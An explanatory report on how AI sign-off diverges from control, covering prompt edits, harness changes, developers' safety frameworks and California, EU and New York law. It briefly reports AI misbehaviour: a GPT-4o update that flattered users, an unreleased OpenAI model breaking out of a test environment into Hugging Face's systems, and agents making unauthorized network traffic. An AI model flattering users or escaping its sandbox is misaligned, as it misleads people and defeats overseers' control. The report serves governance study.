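# When documented accountability diverges from who actually controls an AI system

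## Signing off an AI system and being able to change it

At companies that build AI systems, a chief executive, a safety officer or a committee reviews test results and approves a model for release, and the company records who approved it. Once the system is running, engineers, product managers and outside suppliers can change what it does, and so, increasingly, can AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) working for them. In a very small company, the same people may approve the system and change it. Where they are different people, the person accountable for a system may have no way to affect it.

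In April 2025, people who approve an AI system and people who can change it both acted on one ChatGPT update within a few days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the company tested a new version of GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, with automated tests, hands-on trials by in-house experts, safety evaluations and a trial on a small group of users. Some of the experts thought the model felt slightly off, but the quantitative results looked good, and OpenAI decided to launch. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. The new version turned out to flatter people and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI added text to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before the user's messages, to reduce the worst of this behavior. On Monday it began withdrawing the approved version, which took about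 24 hours.

OpenAI does not name the person who approved the launch or the person who edited the prompt. The approver could approve or reject a launch after a round of evaluation, while the editor could change how the released product answered people on a Sunday night.

That edit was a repair the company wanted. In May, someone used the same kind of access for another purpose at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to an xAI statement printed by VentureBeat, the person changed the prompt of its chatbot Grok at about 3:15 in the morning and bypassed the code review for prompt changes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI blamed the edit for answers about "white genocide" in South Africa and reversed it.

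### Sign-off, authority, accountability and control

A sign-off is a recorded decision, by a person or body authorized to make it, that a system may be trained, released or changed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an example in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Staff write a risk report, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the deployment plans that follow from it.

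Their right to decide is formal authority, a power that rules, contracts or policies assign to someone. Formal authority can go unused. Anthropic's board and a separate trust that helps choose the board must approve a risk report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' systems already pose. Otherwise, they learn of the decision after the two officers have made it.

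Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and to bear consequences for it. It needs an audience with some power, such as an employer, regulator or court, that can ask questions and pass judgment. Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026), in *Taming artificial intelligence*, write that control enables people to get good outcomes, while accountability motivates them to do so. A person can easily be accountable without having control. Grote and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which pilots could not override flawed software.

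Control is harder to define, because writers on AI use the word for several different things. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a person's ability to detect that something is seriously wrong, challenge the decision behind it, stop the system, and reverse what was done. That person must also have something to lose by failing to act. Someone who can only warn, audit or recommend does not meet this definition, nor does someone who intervenes too late to alter the outcome. Some acts cannot be reversed, such as publishing a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download, so control over them is possible only beforehand.

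The last item in the definition, having something to lose, is accountability. Including it makes sense in a standard for good governance, but it makes the definition misleading as a description of actual companies, because an engineer who could rewrite a chatbot without facing any consequences would count as having no control. It is clearer to use "control" only for the four abilities and to ask separately who is accountable for their use.

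Rosenbacke and colleagues also distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control is whether anyone can in practice monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. An off switch provides technical control, but it doesn't help if the one employee who has noticed the problem isn't allowed to use it, or if the executive who is allowed to use it learns of the problem a month later. The delay can be long even inside the company that built the system. In May 2026, engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorized network traffic from AI agents under test, but the company understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

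*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates control from oversight differently. It reserves "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's use, and classes after-the-fact review and governance work as oversight. By this definition, a system prompt is a control, while OpenAI's Monday rollback was a correction triggered by oversight. The distinction helps avoid the assumption that a committee that reviews a system can also stop it. It fits less well with products that change every few weeks, because reversing a recent release is one of the main ways to govern them.

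*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly still, as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them through a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It stresses that control is relative to who has it and at what level. For example, a chief executive can control whether the company sells a chatbot but have no control over what it tells a particular customer.

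Under these definitions, whoever edited Grok's prompt had the power to change it but not the authority. Economists, following Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, call such effective power over a decision "real authority", whoever holds the formal right. A sign-off can also come without accountability. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named owner for every consequential decision, but they concede that the name is "decoration" if the record it appears on can change nothing.

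### The parts of an AI product

An AI product such as ChatGPT has roughly six parts that someone can change. In the order in which a developer usually puts them together, they are:

1. The base model. Developers expose a neural network to billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, from which it picks up general patterns.
2. Post-training. Developers fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on chosen examples and feedback, so that it behaves like a helpful assistant.
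3. The system prompt. The company writes standing instructions on tone, limits and tasks, which reach the model ahead of whatever the user types.
4. The harness. Software around the model sets its prompts, tools, memory and default settings.
5. Safety filters. Separate checks look at what goes into the model and what comes out, and block harmful material.
6. Deployment. Engineers push a particular combination of code, settings and model version to the system that users reach, and they do it again with every update.

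Engineers use "model" to mean the base model together with its post-training. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, define a model as trained parameters plus their architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. This distinction can determine who is to blame. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the court convicted the developers of an app named AlienChat over obscene output. The court held that the developers' own system-level components had elicited the material, and it did not fault the underlying model.

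Much of an agent's behavior comes from its harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines a harness by four elements: a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result; an interface to tools; management of what the model has in view at any moment; and control mechanisms such as limits and verification. Anyone who can edit the harness can therefore also edit the limits.

In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the trouble to three changes in these outer parts. Staff had lowered a default setting for how long the model thinks, shipped harness code with a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and added a line to the system prompt capping the length of replies. Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's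 programming interface (API) were not affected. An approval that covered only the model would have been no use to Claude Code customers, even though it remained accurate.

Changes to an AI system are cheaper and quicker the further they are from the base model. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training takes less work, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Editing a prompt only requires typing. Prompts are also easier to inspect than weights. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that engineers can compare two versions of a prompt line by line, whereas nobody can tell from looking at a trained model how it will behave. But reading a prompt edit may not reveal its effect. Anthropic tested its prompt instruction limiting response length for several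 weeks without finding a problem, and only a broader set of tests, run after the complaints, showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

### Who can do what in one company

Suppose a company sells a homework assistant to schools. It rents a model from an outside supplier through an API and adds its own system prompt, harness and filters. The table shows an invented but ordinary division of powers. "By order" means the person may demand the action but needs someone else to carry it out.

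| | Approve | Edit | Deploy | Detect | Stop | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Yes | No | No | Hears later | By order | By order |
| Safety officer | Yes | No | No | At the next scheduled test | By order | By order |
| Product manager | No | Prompt and settings | Prompt and settings | From complaints | No | Own edits |
| Engineer on call | No | All but the model | All but the model | Outages and slowness | Yes | All but the model |
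| Outside supplier | Its own model only | The model | The model | Faults in its own service | By cutting off access | The model, if it kept the old version |

On Friday the chief executive and the safety officer sign the release. On Saturday night the assistant becomes very slow, and the engineer on call shortens the system prompt to speed it up. One of the deleted lines told the assistant to direct any pupil who mentions self-harm to an adult. The dashboards return to normal. On Monday the supplier replaces the model with a newer version. When the safety officer next tests the assistant on Wednesday, it differs from the approved one in two ways, and she cannot easily separate their effects with that test.

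The executive and the officer signed the release but do not control the assistant. Formally, they can have it stopped within minutes, but they cannot order the reversal of an edit they haven't heard about, so for four days that power is of little use. The officer has authority over Friday's release but not over Saturday's edit. Being formally responsible for a system without authority over the decisions that shape it is called nominal responsibility.

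The people who control the product never sign for it. The engineer can change, deploy, stop and reverse nearly everything, but the approval record doesn't mention her. She answers to her manager for outages and slow replies, and the problem she fixed on Saturday was of that kind. Nobody had made her answerable for what the assistant says to a child in distress, and her monitoring tools would not have shown it. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that AI systems tend to degrade silently instead of crashing, while monitoring concentrates on speed and error rates.

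The supplier's power is the hardest for the company to see. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a supplier selling access to its own model can change that model unilaterally. In a widely quoted test they cite, GPT-4's score at recognizing prime numbers dropped from 84% to 51% within three months. Customers had neither a public list of changes nor an older version to select. In such a case, the homework company's engineer could switch the assistant off but could not bring back the model her employer had approved.

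Grote and colleagues describe both mismatches, accountability without control and control without accountability. They add that one can contribute to the other when the person in control passes accountability to someone who lacks control. At the homework company, for example, the product manager might ask the safety officer to approve "routine prompt updates" in advance for the whole term, which could look innocent. The officer would then be accountable for every edit the product manager makes. Grote and colleagues offer a theory and have not tested it on AI companies, though they cite workplace research in which accountability caused less stress for people who had more control over their work.

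The table does not require one person to hold every power, since all organizations delegate. A hospital director does not operate on patients, and a chief executive with a password to the live system would probably make it less safe. Chin and colleagues allow for control by a group if its sensing, deciding and intervening form a working loop, and Rosenbacke and colleagues also speak of people and institutions. The homework company lacks a link between the engineer, who knows about the edit but has no reason to think it matters, and the officer, who would see at once that it matters but hasn't been told. A message on Saturday night, or a rule that held back prompt edits until the officer had read them, would have given the company control of its product while changing no cell in the engineer's row except "deploy".

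## What AI developers publish about who decides

The largest AI developers publish documents that describe who approves a powerful model and what evidence they look at first, which is enough to fill in the "approve" column of a table like the homework company's. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and a newer Frontier Governance Framework, and Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have similar documents. These documents contain much less about who can edit or deploy a model, or reverse those actions.

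Part of the reason is that these frameworks deal with catastrophes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. An update that makes ChatGPT flatter people, like the GPT-4o release of April 2025, is far less severe. Anthropic likewise leaves lesser harms to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. A company can therefore follow its framework fully and still have no published rule on who may change a chatbot's tone.

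The documents began as voluntary promises. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced that promise in February 2026. Anthropic now recommends strict standards for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to them alone, because if it paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it is clearly ahead of every competitor with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. In other situations, the outcome now depends less on a rule written in advance and more on the judgment of the people who sign off.

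### Who decides, and who can overrule them

At Anthropic, the decision-makers are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 8, 2026, colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders criticize the draft Risk Report, and the two officers see this feedback before they decide. They then promptly send the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board.

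The officers need approval from both bodies only if "marginal risk analysis", the comparison with rivals' risks, plays a major role in the decision. Suppose a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and Anthropic's safeguards reduce that risk without removing it. The two officers can decide alone if Anthropic argues that the safeguards are good enough in themselves, but they need approval if it relies on the argument that the model adds little danger because a rival's model already offers the same help.

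This puts a check on the argument most likely to convince a company in a race. But Anthropic does not say who judges whether the argument plays a major role. The officer's listed duties include "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so the officer could decide whether their own decision needs approval.

The trust has since gained some influence. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026), an April revision lets it request an outside review of a Risk Report, approve the choice of reviewers and receive regular briefings. Without such a request, the company must commission an outside review only when a report both covers models that cross its threshold for automating AI research and withholds information that a safety researcher would consider important. The company asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days, which can embarrass it, but reviewers have no power to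 stop it.

Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends what safeguards a model needs. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, then advises whether the remaining risk is low enough to deploy. OpenAI's leadership, which an appendix to the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, can approve or reject the advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

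On paper, OpenAI's board has the broader veto, because it can overturn any of these decisions, while the policy gives Anthropic's board a say over a Risk Report in only one kind of case. In that case, however, Anthropic's directors must consent, whereas OpenAI's leadership never has to ask its board first. How much a board can achieve by reversing a decision depends on how soon the directors hear of a problem and on whether the company has released something they could still withdraw after a week, such as a chatbot, or something they could not recall, such as published weights.

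The other four companies' frameworks from 2025 are vaguer about people:

- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a risk is acceptable. It leaves their approval to an appropriate governance body inside the company.
- Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025) gives the decision to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or to their delegates.
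- Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) lets a leadership team approve a model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards.
- xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) announces an intention to appoint "risk owners" for areas such as cyberattacks, without identifying who approves a release.

Microsoft's mention of delegates is realistic, since no executive reads every test result. Delegation also means the executive may answer for a decision someone else made. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026), so a 2025 edition may no longer describe current practice.

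### What sets off a decision

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each release. The report covers all models publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, and internal models whose risks significantly exceed those already covered. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any it has analyzed. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research or from misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend).

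Scheduled reviews can catch the combined effect of many small changes, none of which would have justified a review by itself. But an update may be in use for months before it is assessed in the next report.

OpenAI ties its decisions more closely to releases. The *Preparedness Framework* covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, as well as significant changes in how it offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. It also covers incremental updates if they bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. For models subject to European law, OpenAI also promises to reassess a model if it has reason to believe that the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Reasons could include further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new integrations, or a serious incident. Every six months OpenAI decides whether to update the reports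 on its most capable models, and it may skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. Google DeepMind assesses a model before its first external release, and reassesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

Under these rules, whether an update gets a full assessment depends largely on words like "materially" and "significantly." Before ordering one, someone must already suspect that the update has changed the model in an important way. That suspicion has to come from less extensive tests or from the engineers who made the change, and the engineers may not have it.

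OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in 2026, when one of its unreleased models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, an article in The Next Web. OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for every model at least as capable as one called Sol. The monitoring software samples every token, or fragment of text, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It requires roughly 20% more computing. A fixed cutoff leaves less to judgment, but someone still has to estimate which models are above it.

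### Who hears about later changes

A Risk Report describes safeguards as of a particular date. Anthropic promises either to keep its practice in line with that description or to track noteworthy departures, including temporary ones, and report them, generally in the next Risk Report. It also says it should make a strong attempt to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk, but it sets no such standard for temporary changes.

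The public may not learn for months that a safeguard has been weakened. If someone weakens it the day after a report's cutoff date, that report may come out a month later without covering the change, and the next one six months after that. The change would then become public after about seven months.

Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed that the company had left its filters against biological weapons off for 11 months in chats with contractors, about 133 million exchanges in all (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The company also downgraded a verdict from its February report. It deserves credit for publishing this. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve these reports, so if the filters were already off in February, they approved a description of safeguards that was wrong for a large amount of use.

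Anthropic's directors can learn of a problem before the public does. Staff may report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. Complaints about the officer can go to a board member. The board receives a summary of reports every quarter and prompt notice of any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted Risk Report, and any of them might notice that a safeguard it describes isn't running. All this depends on somebody recognizing a change as a breach, so the engineer who shortened the homework assistant's prompt to fix a slowdown would have had nothing to report.

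About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside organization to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The check does not cover "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could establish, for example, that the two officers approved a report and sent it to the board, but would not judge whether they were right to approve it. Anthropic's 2024 review of itself suggests the kind of problem such checks find. Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six.

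Outside evaluators may soon see more than an annual reviewer does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators. He had proposed giving them access like an employee's. If that access extends to live systems, they could notice a disabled filter well before it appears in a Risk Report.

When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risks, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold. Recording in advance what would make an approval out of date suits a product that changes every few weeks. But OpenAI does not name anyone whose job is to watch for those conditions.

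### Prompt edits, small fine-tunes and access to production

In these frameworks, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says who must approve an edit to a system prompt or sets a specific rule for small fine-tunes. However, a small fine-tune that materially changed a model's capabilities would meet OpenAI's test for reassessment.

AI developers publish more about access, but mostly about access to model weights. OpenAI encrypts the weights of unreleased models, logs who uses them and lists approval by several people among its controls. In 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans to require code review for production software, to grant access to weights only temporarily and with a colleague's approval, and to have its security team review infrastructure changes. These measures are mainly meant to prevent theft, but someone can rewrite a deployed system's prompt without stealing anything.

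In May 2025 Anthropic also excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders from the security standard it was adopting for its more capable models. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, so they did not significantly affect the risk of misuse. But it recommends that developers of much more powerful AI, capable of automating research, be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require restrictions or monitoring that apply to everyone, "up to and including the company’s CEO", and to its most privileged engineers. Its own plan for that stage includes central logs of all critical development work, which AI would search for suspicious behavior by people and other AI systems. This part of the policy comes closest to treating the power of technicians as a risk in its own right.

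Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists code review among the measures that can block harmful actions by AI used inside the company. Anthropic promises to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards its Risk Reports describe, so it would have to disclose a decision to abandon code review, but not an edit that passed review and then made a product worse.

The table compares the six companies' frameworks. In the last column, "no rule" means the framework does not specify who must approve such a change.

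| Developer and edition | Who decides | Main trigger | Who hears afterwards | Who else can veto | Prompt edits, small fine-tunes, production access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Every 3–6 months, or a significantly more capable model | Board, trust, staff, public | Board and trust, if rivals' risks are central to the case | No rule for prompts or small fine-tunes; code review appears in the Risk Report |
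| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | Chief executive or a designate, on the advisory group's advice | A frontier release or a material change | Board committee, public | Board, by reversing the decision | No rule for prompts; fine-tunes if the change is material; controls on unreleased weights |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A governance body | First release, or meaningful new capabilities | Possibly governments, if a serious risk remains | None described | No rule for prompts; later versions if capabilities change; security for weights |
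| Meta, February 2025 | A leadership team | A model at or beyond the current frontier | Public, through model documentation | None described | No rule for prompts |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Executive officers or delegates | Early tests that suggest high-risk capabilities | Public, in general terms | None described | No rule for prompts |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not stated; "risk owners" planned | Results on safety benchmarks | Authorities, if a serious threat is imminent | None described | No rule for prompts |

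### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

A sign-off also depends on the staff who prepare the evidence for it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had, at the end of July, disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Dent (2026) relayed the report for Engadget in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. Constantin (2026) added in *OpenAI preparedness team* that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and that nobody appeared to have lost their job.

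On August 18, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report, and The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

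Both accounts say that different people are responsible for different risks, but they disagree about whether those people still make up a team. That matters if risks combine, for example if a model that is good at hacking is also good at evading its monitors. Constantin concludes that no single team now sees all the risks together. OpenAI's reply implies that Jain does, or at least that the people responsible for each risk all report to her. Neither account suggests any change to the advisory group or to the leadership's right to decide, so the formal chain of approval could stay the same while the work beneath it moved. In May, OpenAI had listed a "Head of Preparedness" among the people who could propose changes to its governance framework. The spokesperson's statement did not mention that post.

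On the day of the denial, OpenAI said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin reports that most of the text dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems the company is building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI paused about two weeks of training.

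On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the old framework and rated Astra as Critical, the first model to receive that rating. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said the company was still working on a framework to codify such practices. If OpenAI adopts that rule, someone will have to accept a safety argument while a model is still in training, months before the decision to release it.

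### What the law now requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Because developers must follow their frameworks, the state can enforce promises that would otherwise be voluntary. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a false statement by a developer about its compliance.

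SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe the internal governance practices that ensure it follows its own processes, and how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. The law does not require the company to name a person who decides. OpenAI names a company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, as responsible for compliance. Anthropic addresses the law's specific definitions in separate compliance documents, so regulators would read more than its Responsible Scaling Policy.

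SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law does not define the phrase, so large developers decide what qualifies and must explain in their frameworks how they do so. OpenAI's examples of a material change refer to models covered by European law, and the company gives no separate test for California. A prompt edit does not change the underlying model, so it would be hard to call the result a modified version. The law addresses tampering by insiders only when it involves weights. Frameworks must cover how developers protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification, and developers must report unauthorized modification of weights if it leads to death or injury.

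The European Union goes further on who is responsible. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. That chapter asks signatories to allocate four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk:

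- oversight, for instance by a committee of the board;
- ownership, by executives who manage the risk and respond to incidents;
- support and monitoring, for instance by a chief risk officer;
- assurance, by internal auditors or outside assessors.

Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This requirement addresses nominal responsibility, since a risk owner who cannot get information is responsible largely in name. In its public framework, OpenAI assigns oversight to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited and does not name an executive owner. OpenAI describes the document as a summary of a fuller framework, which may be more specific.

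The Code is also stricter about changes. A developer must update its report on a model if something has materially undermined the reasons for accepting the risks. The Code's examples include further post-training, access to additional tools and new ways of building the model into products, so the rule covers some changes to the harness. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers receive the change. Most prompt edits and small fine-tunes would still not be material enough to require an update. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. An ordinary fine-tune uses far less.

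New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she and the legislature had agreed to replace much of the text with provisions modeled on California's SB 53, including requirements to publish a framework and make new disclosures for substantially modified models. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. Unlike British rules for senior bankers, neither state's law makes a named executive personally accountable for a model.

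## How a model's behavior changes after approval

Most changes to a released AI product are too minor to count as a "substantially modified" model in California or to reopen a safety assessment in Europe. Companies make these changes in roughly five ways. The table shows the usual arrangement, though practice varies.

| Change | Who can usually make it | How fast it reaches users | How to undo it | New safety review? |
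|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt edit | Product managers, engineers | Minutes | Restore the old text | Rarely |
| Default setting | Product managers, engineers | Minutes, for everyone who hasn't chosen a setting | Switch it back | Rarely |
| Harness code | Engineers, and AI agents working for them | With the next software release | Restore the old code, or find the fault and ship a fix | Rarely, though colleagues review the code |
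| Fine-tune | The developer's training staff, or a customer using a fine-tuning service | Hours to weeks | Return to the earlier version of the model | If capabilities change materially |
| Supplier's model update | The supplier | Whenever the supplier chooses | Return to the old model, if the supplier still offers it | Perhaps by the supplier, rarely by the customer |

In 2025 someone at xAI edited Grok's prompt, whereas OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o was a new version of the model itself.

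Undoing a change only affects later answers. If a coding agent writes worse programs for four days because of a line in its prompt, deleting the line doesn't fix the programs it has already written.

Changes to default settings are easy to overlook because they leave the model and its instructions unchanged. Claude Code, for example, tells the model what level of thinking to use with each request. The model can work at any level, so approval of the model seems to cover them all. A product team then picks the level most customers get.

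Harness code usually gets the most checking because software companies already review code and run automated tests before a release. But those checks mainly look for software faults. A reviewer can correctly find that the code does what its author intended without considering how it will affect the model's behavior.

Fine-tuning spreads small adjustments across many of the model's weights, so nobody can remove one unwanted behavior the way an editor deletes a sentence.

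### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's account of the trouble with Claude Code gives dates for each of the three changes and explains why staff were slow to find the causes.

In February 2026 Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with high "reasoning effort" as the default. The model occasionally thought for so long that the program appeared frozen to some users. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks, and it let customers do more within their usage limits. On March 4 the company made medium the default and explained why in a message inside the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed on medium. On April 7 the company reversed the decision, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff".

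Nobody had hidden this change or skipped the tests. It still lasted 34 days, partly because an option to switch back does little for people who never change their settings.

On March 26, engineers shipped a change to Claude Code meant to make resuming an old session faster and cheaper. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made its previous edits. It also uses a cache to avoid processing the same text again. After an hour of inactivity the cache is empty and the whole conversation has to be reprocessed, so the engineers decided to drop the old reasoning once, when a session resumed after that long a break. Because of a bug, the program kept dropping it on every later turn of the session.

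The model kept working with less and less record of what it was trying to do, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The bug also made later requests miss the cache, so a change meant to reduce computation probably increased it. Anthropic believes these cache misses are why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast.

The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and a period of use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One was an internal server-side trial. The other changed how the model's thinking was displayed and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version that customers used. Staff took more than a week to find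 and confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10. Anthropic later ran its AI reviewer on the same code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so when Anthropic released it on April 16, the company added a line to Claude Code's prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless a task needed more detail. Earlier tests had found no drop in performance, but when staff removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, one evaluation showed that this line lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. It says the line hurt coding in combination with other prompt changes, so testing the line alone might have found nothing. The drop is modest, and Anthropic doesn't say which evaluation showed it or how much the score normally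 varies.

The complaints started in early March, and at first Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. Each change affected different customers at different times. Between March 26 and April 7, for instance, the lower default and the caching bug were both live. A user who had chosen high effort but left sessions idle was affected only by the bug, while a user who kept the default and worked without long breaks got only the shallower thinking. Restoring the default on April 7 helped only the second user. After the bug was fixed, there were about six days with none of the three problems. Anthropic then introduced the length limit on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so a user who got worse code on April 17 could reasonably have blamed the model.

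Outsiders could document the symptoms. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first toward editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms fit the causes it found. Laurenzo had no list of internal changes to compare with her detailed evidence of a decline, and Anthropic could not reproduce the decline even though it had that list.

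Anthropic has since tightened its controls on prompt edits. Every change to Claude Code's system prompt must now go through broad evaluations for each model, and staff continue to test the effect of individual lines. New software makes prompt edits easier to review and audit. Staff must ensure that instructions written for one model apply only to that model. For any change that might make the product less intelligent, Anthropic promises a trial period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout. More employees will use the exact version that customers have.

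These are controls on quality. Anthropic mentions no safety review of any of the three changes, and nothing in its description suggests that a review would have found a danger. But a prompt line that weakened a safeguard could have reached the product the same way. Some customers wanted notice of edits. One commenter quoted by InfoQ objected that Anthropic had published benchmark results for an older prompt and then changed that prompt "out from underneath users". Anthropic has opened an account on X to explain product decisions, but it has not promised to announce each prompt edit.

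All three changes had the ordinary aim of making Claude Code faster or less wordy. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* connects such adjustments to an industry-wide shortage of computing power and notes that earlier complaints about Claude came from infrastructure bugs. If the shortage lasts, engineers will still have reasons to trim what a model reads, thinks and writes.

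### Small fine-tunes with broad effects

Unlike the Claude Code changes, fine-tuning alters the model's weights, and it can affect how the model behaves on subjects the training examples didn't cover.

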